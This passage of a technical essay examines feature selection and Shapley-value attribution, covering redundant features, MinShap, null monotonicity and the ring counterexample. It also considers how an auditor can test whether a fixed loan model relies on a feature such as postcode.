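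Adding copies of a feature can also reverse a ranking. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, consider three yes/no features and an outcome that is "yes" if the first feature and at least one of the other two are. The features' Shapley values, based on the information they provide about the outcome, are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. Adding three copies of the first feature lowers its value to 0.15, the same as each copy's, and raises the other two to 0.18. Catav and colleagues warn that this penalises thorough research. A scientist who suspects that a mechanism causes a disease might measure many proteins involved in that mechanism, which would make each protein look less important.

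If the learner instead uses one column and ignores its copy, as XGBoost can, the result depends on whether it chooses the same one every time. If it does, that column passes and the copy fails. The selected set loses no information, but someone reading the list might conclude that the rejected column is unrelated to the outcome.

If the choice between two identical columns changes at random from run to run, each column gets the full score in about half the runs and zero in the rest. Boruta's binomial test would then usually leave both columns tentative, because it checks whether the hit rate differs from one half. Powershap requires a score above the noise average in every run, so after ten runs the chance that either column passes is only 1 in 512. LLpowershap's Mann–Whitney test would also reject both, since each wins only about half its comparisons. When both columns are rejected, the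 analyst loses their information completely. Merging identical columns before the test prevents these problems, but near-copies are harder to recognise.

### MinShap: the minimum instead of the average

Zheng and Raskutti propose replacing the average in the Shapley value with the minimum. A feature then scores above zero only if it improves the prediction no matter which other features are already known. In the chain, the minimum is 0 for X₁ and X₂ and 1 for X₃, so the method selects only X₃.

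This works under a condition called null monotonicity: if a feature adds nothing once a set S is known, it also adds nothing once any larger set is known. The minimum is then zero exactly when the feature adds nothing once all the other features are known.

The condition fails for exclusive-or. Suppose A and B are independent, fair coin tosses and the target is whether exactly one of them is heads. Knowing only one toss doesn't help predict the target, but knowing both determines it. Each feature's minimum contribution is therefore zero, so MinShap drops both, even though both are necessary and have positive Shapley values.

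Zheng and Raskutti derive null monotonicity from two assumptions. One is that the outcome does not cause any of the features. The other, called faithfulness, is that features are independent only where the causal structure requires it, never because effects happen to cancel out. Exclusive-or violates faithfulness. But the condition can fail even when both assumptions hold. Suppose that

M = Z + N

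Y = Z + ε

where M is a blood reading, Z is the hormone it is meant to measure and N is interference from another substance. Z, N and ε are independent, with a variance of 1. N alone reveals nothing about Y. Once M is known, however, N lowers the expected squared error from 1.5 to 1, because subtracting it from M recovers Z. If the table also contains Z, MinShap is still right to drop N, which adds nothing once Z is known. If nobody measured Z, MinShap drops N even though it is necessary.

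When two columns are identical, MinShap drops both, even though they satisfy null monotonicity. Each adds nothing once the other is known, so its minimum contribution is zero. Knockoffs have the same weakness because they also test each feature given all the others.

Nilsson and colleagues argue that exact redundancy is rare, because measurement noise makes most real distributions strictly positive. Two thermometers with independent errors are then both necessary, since their average is more accurate than either reading. But the gain from adding the second can be tiny. If the true temperature has a variance of 1 and each thermometer's error has a variance of 0.01, the first reading reduces the squared error in estimating the temperature by 0.99 and the second by only 0.005. With a table of ordinary size, a test could easily fail to detect that either thermometer is necessary.

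### How MinShap performs

Checking every set of features would take too long, so Zheng and Raskutti use a sample:

1. Draw K random orders of the features.
2. In each order, add the features one at a time, retrain the model each time, and record how much each feature reduces the squared error.
3. Take the smallest reduction for each feature.
4. Select the feature if this reduction exceeds a threshold, which is about 2.4 standard errors for a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

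The method does not need many orders if few features are necessary. With eight necessary features, a redundant one has at least a 1 in 9 chance of coming after all of them in any one order. The chance that this happens at least once is about 61 per cent with eight orders and 99.7 per cent with 50. However, a necessary feature has to exceed the threshold in every order, so extra orders can make the test miss more necessary features.

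Zheng and Raskutti compared MinShap with three other methods on simulated tables with 3,000 rows and 20 features, using 50 orders and XGBoost. The first was the lasso. The second, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), measures how much the error rises when a feature is removed. The third, the generalised covariance measure, checks whether a feature and the outcome are still correlated after the effects of the other features have been subtracted from both. MinShap was the most accurate in all four simulated settings. Its selections were also more stable than LOCO's, with an average overlap between the lists from two repetitions of 0.78 to 0.98, compared with 0.67 to 0.74. Zheng and Raskutti also ran LOCO on many subsamples and kept only the features it selected most often. This did about as well as MinShap in three of the four settings, but took much longer.

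These simulations hardly test the exclusive-or problem, because most of the interacting features were correlated with each other or had effects of their own. MinShap did worse than LOCO and the covariance measure when the table had few rows, and its accuracy fell as the number of necessary features grew. Zheng and Raskutti did not compare MinShap with Boruta or any other method that uses noise features.

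On real data, MinShap's shorter feature lists sometimes lost information. With random forests on a dataset of Californian house prices, MinShap selected only income, latitude and longitude. The covariance measure selected seven of the eight features, and a model trained on those seven had an error of 0.316, compared with 0.346 for MinShap's three.

### Why scientists keep redundant features

There is a good case for removing redundant features when the goal is prediction. Nilsson and colleagues simulated small tables with five necessary and five redundant features, and a linear classifier made fewer errors when they trained it on only the necessary ones. Kursa and Rudnicki consider a minimal set of features useful for choosing genetic markers.

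A minimal set can leave out too much, however, when the goal is to understand a disease. Suppose that in the chain, X₁ is the activity of a gene, X₂ the amount of a protein it produces, X₃ the size of a tumour and Y the patient's survival time. Tumour size is enough to predict survival, so a minimal selection drops the gene and the protein. But a researcher looking for a treatment would be most interested in those two, because changing either would change everything after it in the chain.

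A minimal set can also depend more on measurement quality than on biology. Nilsson and colleagues give the example of transcription factors, which control the activity of other genes. Many play a part in cancer, but they are often present in amounts too small to measure well. A gene that is easier to measure may predict the disease better, even if it plays a smaller part in it.

Catav and colleagues designed a score for this kind of research. They replace the average in the Shapley value with the maximum, so a feature's score is the largest improvement it makes to any set of other features. In the chain, measured by squared error, the features score 1, 2 and 3. In their own example, the scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, no matter how many copies of the first feature the table contains. But with real data, the largest of many estimated improvements is likely to be above zero even for an uninformative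 feature, so the score would still need a benchmark such as noise.

Researchers disagree about whether to select a feature like N, which only removes interference from another feature. Boruta selected one such feature in the simulation by Li, Gan and colleagues. This was correct by Nilsson and colleagues' definition, under which the feature was weakly relevant. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) argues that such a feature should get no importance when the aim is to explain the data. That seems right for finding the causes of a disease, but not for designing a blood test, where the feature would be used to correct the reading.

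An all-relevant test keeps redundant features, but it does not separate causes from by-products. A protein that predicts survival only because it rises and falls with another protein would pass the test, and so would a gene in the causal chain. The selected features are therefore candidates for experiments, and the list is more useful if it shows which of them are redundant. *Sequential Feature Classification in the Context of Redundancies* (2020) describes a method that uses random forests and statistical tests to separate strongly relevant features from weakly relevant ones.

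## Whether an attribution shows what a given model uses

A researcher who selects genes or proteins uses a model to learn about a disease, while an auditor wants to learn about the model itself. Suppose a bank uses boosted trees to decide on loans, and a regulator asks whether the decisions depend on the applicant's postcode. A shadow-feature test seems to answer this. A score higher than noise would mean that postcode carries information about repayment and that the bank's model therefore relies on it, while a score no higher than noise would mean that the model ignores it.

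Neither conclusion follows, because the test concerns information and the regulator's question concerns reliance. A feature is informative if it carries information about the outcome, which depends on the population and not on any model. A model relies on a feature if its output changes when the feature changes. All four combinations are possible:

| | The model relies on it | The model does not rely on it |
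|---|---|---|
| Informative feature | Income, in a model that approves applicants with high incomes | Temperature in Fahrenheit, in a model that uses only the Celsius column |
| Uninformative feature | The ID number in Loecher's Titanic forest | A noise column that no tree splits on |

Zheng and Raskutti similarly distinguish attribution, which measures how much a feature contributes to a prediction, from selection, which determines whether the feature is redundant. A high score may not even show that a feature is informative, because a chance correlation in a finite table can make the feature outscore the injected noise in repeated runs.

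### The test trains other models

The bank's model has no input for a noise column. Adding one to the table doesn't change the model's output, so the column's interventional Shapley value is exactly zero. To get a useful noise score, an analyst has to train new models on the enlarged table, and the bank doesn't use any of these models to decide on loans.

The result therefore describes which columns a learner tends to use when trained on a table. It is relevant to the bank's model only if the analyst has the bank's training data, program and settings, because changing the learner alone can halve the number of selected features. Even with an exact copy of the set-up, the result can mislead if two columns, such as postcode and school district, carry nearly the same information, because the bank's model may rely on one while most of the test models rely on the other.

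*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to handle this variation that Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed in 2019. This method measures a feature's importance in every model that predicts nearly as well as the best one. If the feature is important in all of these models, and the bank's model is one of them, it is important in the bank's model. If it is unimportant in some of them, the auditor has to examine the bank's model itself.

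### Models that rely on noise

An overfitted model can rely on a feature that carries no information, as Loecher's forest relied on ID numbers. Auditors have good reason to look for such features, because a bank could refuse someone a loan because of a chance pattern in its training data. A noise test hides these features by correctly rejecting them as uninformative, even though the model still uses them.

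Suppose the bank requires a repayment probability of at least 0.80, and a noise column lowers an applicant's predicted probability from 0.82 to 0.78, so the applicant loses the loan. The column's absolute score would be similar to that of other noise columns, and its loss-based score would be close to zero if it helps some predictions as much as it harms others. LLpowershap would therefore be even less likely than powershap to alert the auditor.

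Corrections that reduce the credit for noise have the same drawback. Loecher's shrinking did not alter the forest, so changing a passenger's ID number would affect the prediction as much as before. Zhu and colleagues recognise that a feature with a low score may still matter to the model, so they offer a second score that averages the largest absolute Shapley value in each range instead of the smallest. In their simulation with 50 features, this score ranked a randomly chosen informative feature above a randomly chosen uninformative one 81 per cent of the time, two percentage points less than their main correction. That small loss is acceptable in an audit, where missing a feature that the model uses is the worse mistake.

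*Permutation Feature Importance*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, suggests SHAP importance for finding which features a model used, because that measure does not depend on prediction error. This is good advice if the analyst compares the scores with zero instead of noise. The interventional Shapley value of an unused feature is always zero, so a non-zero value, if computed exactly, proves that the model uses the feature, even if noise would have scored higher. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* shows that conditional values are guaranteed to be zero for an unused feature only when it is independent of the others.

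### How a score of zero can hide reliance

The guarantee does not hold in reverse. In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang describe a model that predicts how many extra-curricular activities a student takes up. Its features are whether the student is an honours student, whether their home is urban, and whether they study humanities, arts or sciences. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, it predicts 7 if they study arts and have an urban home, 4 if they study arts and have a non-urban home, and 0 if they study humanities or sciences. All twelve combinations of feature values are equally common.

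For an honours student from an urban home who studies sciences, the prediction is 1. Without honours status it would be 0, whereas changing the home or the field, or both, would make no difference. Yet the Shapley value of honours status is zero, because what it adds depends on what is already known:

| Already known | Average output | Output once honours status is known | Change | Share of orders |
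|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.42 | 1 | −0.42 | 1/3 |
| Urban home | 1.67 | 1 | −0.67 | 1/6 |
| Sciences | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | 1/6 |
| Urban home and sciences | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | 1/3 |

The high numbers for arts students raise the average, so honours status lowers the expected output when the field of study is unknown and raises it when the field is known. These changes cancel exactly, so honours status gets a value of zero. The urban home gets 0.08 and sciences gets −0.50. In an earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that such scores are likely to mislead decision makers. The calculation is correct, but a reader who takes zero to mean "no influence" will misunderstand the prediction.

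A global SHAP score would avoid this mistake, because the changes cancel for only four of the twelve kinds of student. Averaging the absolute SHAP values over all twelve gives honours status a score of 0.47.

### The ring

Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that the changes can cancel in every row. In their example, two features are the coordinates of points on a ring, and the model's output varies with both. The interventional Shapley value of the first feature is still zero at every point on the ring. Its global SHAP score is therefore also zero, so an analyst who drops features with low scores would drop it first.

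Four points are enough to show how this works. Suppose that the only rows that occur are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally often, and that the model is

f = x₁(1 − 4x₂²)

For all four rows, the output is simply x₁. For combinations that never occur, such as (1, 1), it is −3x₁.

For the row (1, 0), the calculation starts from the average output, which is 0. If the program adds x₁ first, it sets x₁ to 1 and takes x₂ from random rows. Half the time x₂ is 0 and the output is 1; otherwise x₂ is 1 or −1 and the output is −3. The average is −1, so x₁ contributes −1. If the program adds x₂ first, the average output stays at 0, and x₁ then raises it to 1. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of −1 and +1, which is zero. At (−1, 0) the signs are reversed and the value is again zero, and at the other two points x₁ contributes nothing in either order. Its global SHAP score is therefore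 zero, although it determines the output in every real row. The score of x₂, which isn't needed to predict the output in these rows, is 0.5.

The changes cancel only because of the model's outputs on rows that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the freedom to choose those outputs to construct the ring example. They divided the plane into a grid of cells, each with its own output. Because Shapley values are weighted sums of these outputs, they could use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to search for outputs that made the first feature's Shapley value zero in every cell on the ring. Among these, they looked for the largest difference between two cells that differed only in the first feature. When they required the Shapley value to be zero off the ring too, they found no model that depended on the feature.

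They then proved that no such model exists. If a feature's interventional Shapley value is zero at every combination of values that the features can take individually, including combinations that don't occur in the data, then the model's output does not depend on that feature at any of them. The converse also holds.

The proof splits the Shapley value into A − B, where A averages the model's expected output over sets of known features that include the feature in question, and B averages it over sets that do not. B cannot depend on the feature, because every set in B leaves it hidden. If the Shapley value is zero everywhere, A equals B, so A cannot depend on the feature either. It is harder to show that the model itself must then be independent of the feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that the operations of hiding features form a solvable Lie algebra, so one can write them all as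 triangular matrices in the same coordinates. The operation that turns the model into A is therefore reversible, and reversing it does not introduce any dependence on the feature.

### Shuffling every column

The theorem leads to a simple correction:

1. Shuffle every column of the table separately.
2. Compute Shapley values for the shuffled rows, and use the shuffled table to fill in hidden features as well.
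3. Average the absolute values for each feature.

Unlike shadow features, the shuffled columns are not used in training, and the model does not change. In the four-point example, the shuffled table contains all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1, and the score of x₁ rises from 0 to 0.5.

In practice, scores are rarely exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a result for low ones. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, the table has d features and a feature's score on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature has a mean squared difference from the model of less than

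d²ε

A similar bound, with an added term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP, a popular program that estimates Shapley values for any kind of model. The bound holds even if its estimates are poor.

The bound is too loose to be useful for most tables. A function that always outputs 0.5 ignores every feature, yet its squared difference from a model with outputs between 0 and 1 is never more than 0.25. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 0.25/d², which is about 0.0006 for 20 features and 0.00004 for the 79 features of the mortality model. The bound also applies to an average over shuffled rows, so the difference could be much larger on real rows if their combinations of feature values are rare after shuffling.

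A high score on the shuffled table doesn't show that the feature affects real predictions either. In the four-point example, x₂ still scores 0.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as the first choice for dropping features. They offer the correction to people who already use it that way.

Ordinary training is unlikely to make a feature's values cancel exactly in every row, but a developer who wanted to hide something could arrange it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention 2020 work in which Slack and colleagues exploited the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair. Partial cancellation, which lowers a score without bringing it to zero, can happen unintentionally.

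### One function, two rankings

Path-dependent TreeSHAP does not fill in hidden features from other rows, but its results depend on how each tree is arranged. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* shows this with two trees that compute the same function. Both output 2.03 when x₂ is negative. When x₂ is positive, they output 1 if x₁ is negative and 2 if x₁ is positive. One tree splits on x₂ first and the other on x₁.

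The training rows are distributed as follows: 33 per cent have both features negative, 27 per cent have only x₁ negative, 1 per cent have only x₂ negative, and 39 per cent have neither negative. With these shares, the two possible first splits reduce impurity by almost the same amount, so a slightly different sample could lead the training program to either tree. The table gives the Shapley values for rows in which only x₁ is negative, and the global SHAP scores over all rows:

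| Version of TreeSHAP | Tree | x₁, these rows | x₂, these rows | x₁, global | x₂, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | Splits on x₂ first | −0.49 | −0.25 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Path-dependent | Splits on x₁ first | −0.29 | −0.45 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Interventional | Either | −0.40 | −0.35 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The path-dependent version ranks x₁ above x₂ for one tree and below it for the other, both in these rows and overall. If a noise feature scored 0.30, x₁ would pass with one tree and x₂ with the other, although the predictions are identical. Interventional values are the same for both trees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also supports choosing them for an audit, since it recommends interventional values for debugging and conditional values for measuring predictive importance in the observed data.

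### Outputs for impossible houses

Interventional values still depend on how the model treats unrealistic rows. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defend them on causal grounds in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). They argue that dropping a feature means intervening on the model's input, so its replacement values should come from its overall distribution. Conditional values mix up a feature's effect in the model with what it reveals about other features. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues see serious problems with both approaches in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). The conditional approach requires another model of how the features are related, while the interventional one tests the model on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

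Borgonovo and colleagues show how large the second problem can be. They fitted a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features to a dataset of 506 Boston house values, which average 22.5 (in thousands of dollars). The regression explained 92 per cent of the variance on test data, more than a neural network or a random forest. One house had a value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, but the Shapley value of its property tax rate was 448. A house's Shapley values must sum to its prediction minus the average, here about −16.5, so those of the other twelve features must have totalled about −465. The program computed these values by combining the house's features with those of other houses, and the model predicted a price of −1,000 for one combination.

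The Shapley value of 448 correctly describes the regression formula, which does give such outputs, but it is little help in understanding how the tax rate affects predictions for real houses.

Shuffling a column also creates unrealistic rows, so permutation importance has the same problem. For the Boston regression, it ranked the share of land zoned for large plots first, with a score of about 220. Borgonovo and colleagues then restricted the shuffling:

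1. Replace each value by the value with the same rank in a standard normal distribution.
2. Predict each feature from the others, and record the errors.
3. Shuffle the errors across rows and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The new values stay within the feature's original range, and they keep its correlations if the features follow a joint normal distribution after step 1. With this restriction, the score for zoning dropped from 220 to 0.72, and highway access and the tax rate scored highest. SHAP had also ranked these two features highest, even though its values were absurdly large.

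The problem was much smaller for the random forest. A forest averages outcomes from its training rows, so it cannot predict a price below the lowest in its training data, let alone −1,000. This makes the Boston example less worrying for shadow-feature selection, which mostly uses trees. But forests still had a problem when Borgonovo and colleagues repeated a simulation in which the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, unrestricted shuffling overstated the importance of both in the forest.

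Restricted shuffling also changes what the score measures, which becomes how much a feature adds beyond the others. In this simulation, the first and third features both have a weight of 1, so the outcome responds equally to each. But the first is one of the correlated pair, and its correct score under restricted shuffling is only 0.033, compared with 0.176 for the third. An auditor who used this score to measure reliance would greatly underestimate the first feature. Unrestricted shuffling is more suitable for a linear model because its expected score depends only on the feature's own weight and variance, as Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) prove in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*.

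### When several methods agree

Since every method has weaknesses, analysts often apply several and trust the results on which the methods agree. In Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Molnar warns against rejecting all methods for being imperfect. One of his examples is the partial dependence plot, which Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026) defines as showing how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. In theory, correlated features make these plots unreliable, but in Molnar's experience they usually look much like the plots from a method designed for correlated features.

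In the four-point example, a second method can detect the reliance on x₁ that the global SHAP score misses. Shuffling x₁ changes the output in about five rows out of eight. A partial dependence plot also shows the reliance, but with the wrong sign. The output equals x₁ in every real row, yet the plotted line falls as x₁ rises because the plot also uses combinations of inputs that never occur.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share a bias. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs had a watermark. In another, half of each did, and in a third, none did. They then applied five attribution methods, including Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks.

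All five methods highlighted the watermark in test images, whichever data the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance the methods assigned to that area, while the watermark's link to dogs during training explained at most 3 per cent. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar pictures.

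Testing the networks on different images showed that only the one trained with mostly watermarked dogs had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog. It ranked a random dog above a random cat 92 per cent of the time on images similar to its training set, but only 79 per cent when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The network trained on the balanced version scored 89 per cent on both sets. The five attribution methods had therefore agreed without revealing what each model had learned. These results are for images, and Shapley values for trees may well be more reliable.

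### Direct checks on a fixed model

An auditor who can run the bank's model can test whether it relies on a feature without using an attribution. The website Live in the Future describes a theorem showing that attributions can do no better than random guessing at three tasks: describing how a model behaves near a given input, finding spurious features, and working out what an applicant would have to change to get a different decision. Once the task is clearly defined, running the model repeatedly on changed inputs works better.

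The available checks answer different questions:

| Check | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does any tree split on the feature? | The model may rely on it | The model does not rely on it |
| Does changing the feature in a real row change the output? | The model relies on it | The model does not rely on it for the values tried in that row |
| Does shuffling the column change the outputs? | The model relies on it, but perhaps only in unrealistic rows | The model does not rely on it in the rows tried |
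| Does shuffling the column raise the error on unseen rows? | The model relies on it, and this usually improves its predictions | The feature does not improve its predictions, but the model may still rely on it |
| Does the error rise after retraining without the feature? | The other features cannot fully replace it | The learner can do without it, but the original model may still rely on it |

Changing one feature in a real row is the most direct check, and with trees it can be exhaustive, because a tree's output depends only on which side of each threshold a value falls. If the bank's trees compare income with twelve thresholds, thirteen test values cover every possible income for that applicant: one below the lowest threshold, one above the highest, and one in each gap between. The auditor should also check that the changed row is plausible, since doubling an applicant's income without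 changing the tax payments may describe a person who could not exist.

Comparing errors on training and unseen rows helps find reliance on noise. As scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* explains, a feature that is important on the training rows but not on unseen ones might be causing the model to overfit. The auditor can confirm this by shuffling the feature on unseen rows. If the outputs change but the error doesn't rise, the model is relying on a feature that doesn't improve its predictions.

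None of the checks on a fixed model detects indirect influence. If the bank's model has no postcode column but uses the distance to the nearest branch, it may still treat neighbourhoods differently. Changing the postcode would have no effect, and the postcode's interventional Shapley value would be zero. Its conditional Shapley value might not be zero, because postcode helps to predict the distance. Kumar and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a feature with only indirect influence should get credit. For a regulator concerned about discrimination, indirect influence may be the main issue, and a zero from any of the direct checks would be falsely reassuring.

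Removing a feature and retraining the model shows whether the other features can replace it. Hooker and colleagues show that in linear regression, the weights of the remaining features change to make up for whatever part of the missing feature they can predict. In the simulation with ten features, removing the first would raise the weight of the feature correlated with it from 1 to about 1.9. The squared error would rise by only about a fifth as much as if the two were independent. Similarly, a bank might find that it could drop postcode with almost no loss of accuracy, even though its present model relies on postcode for every decision.
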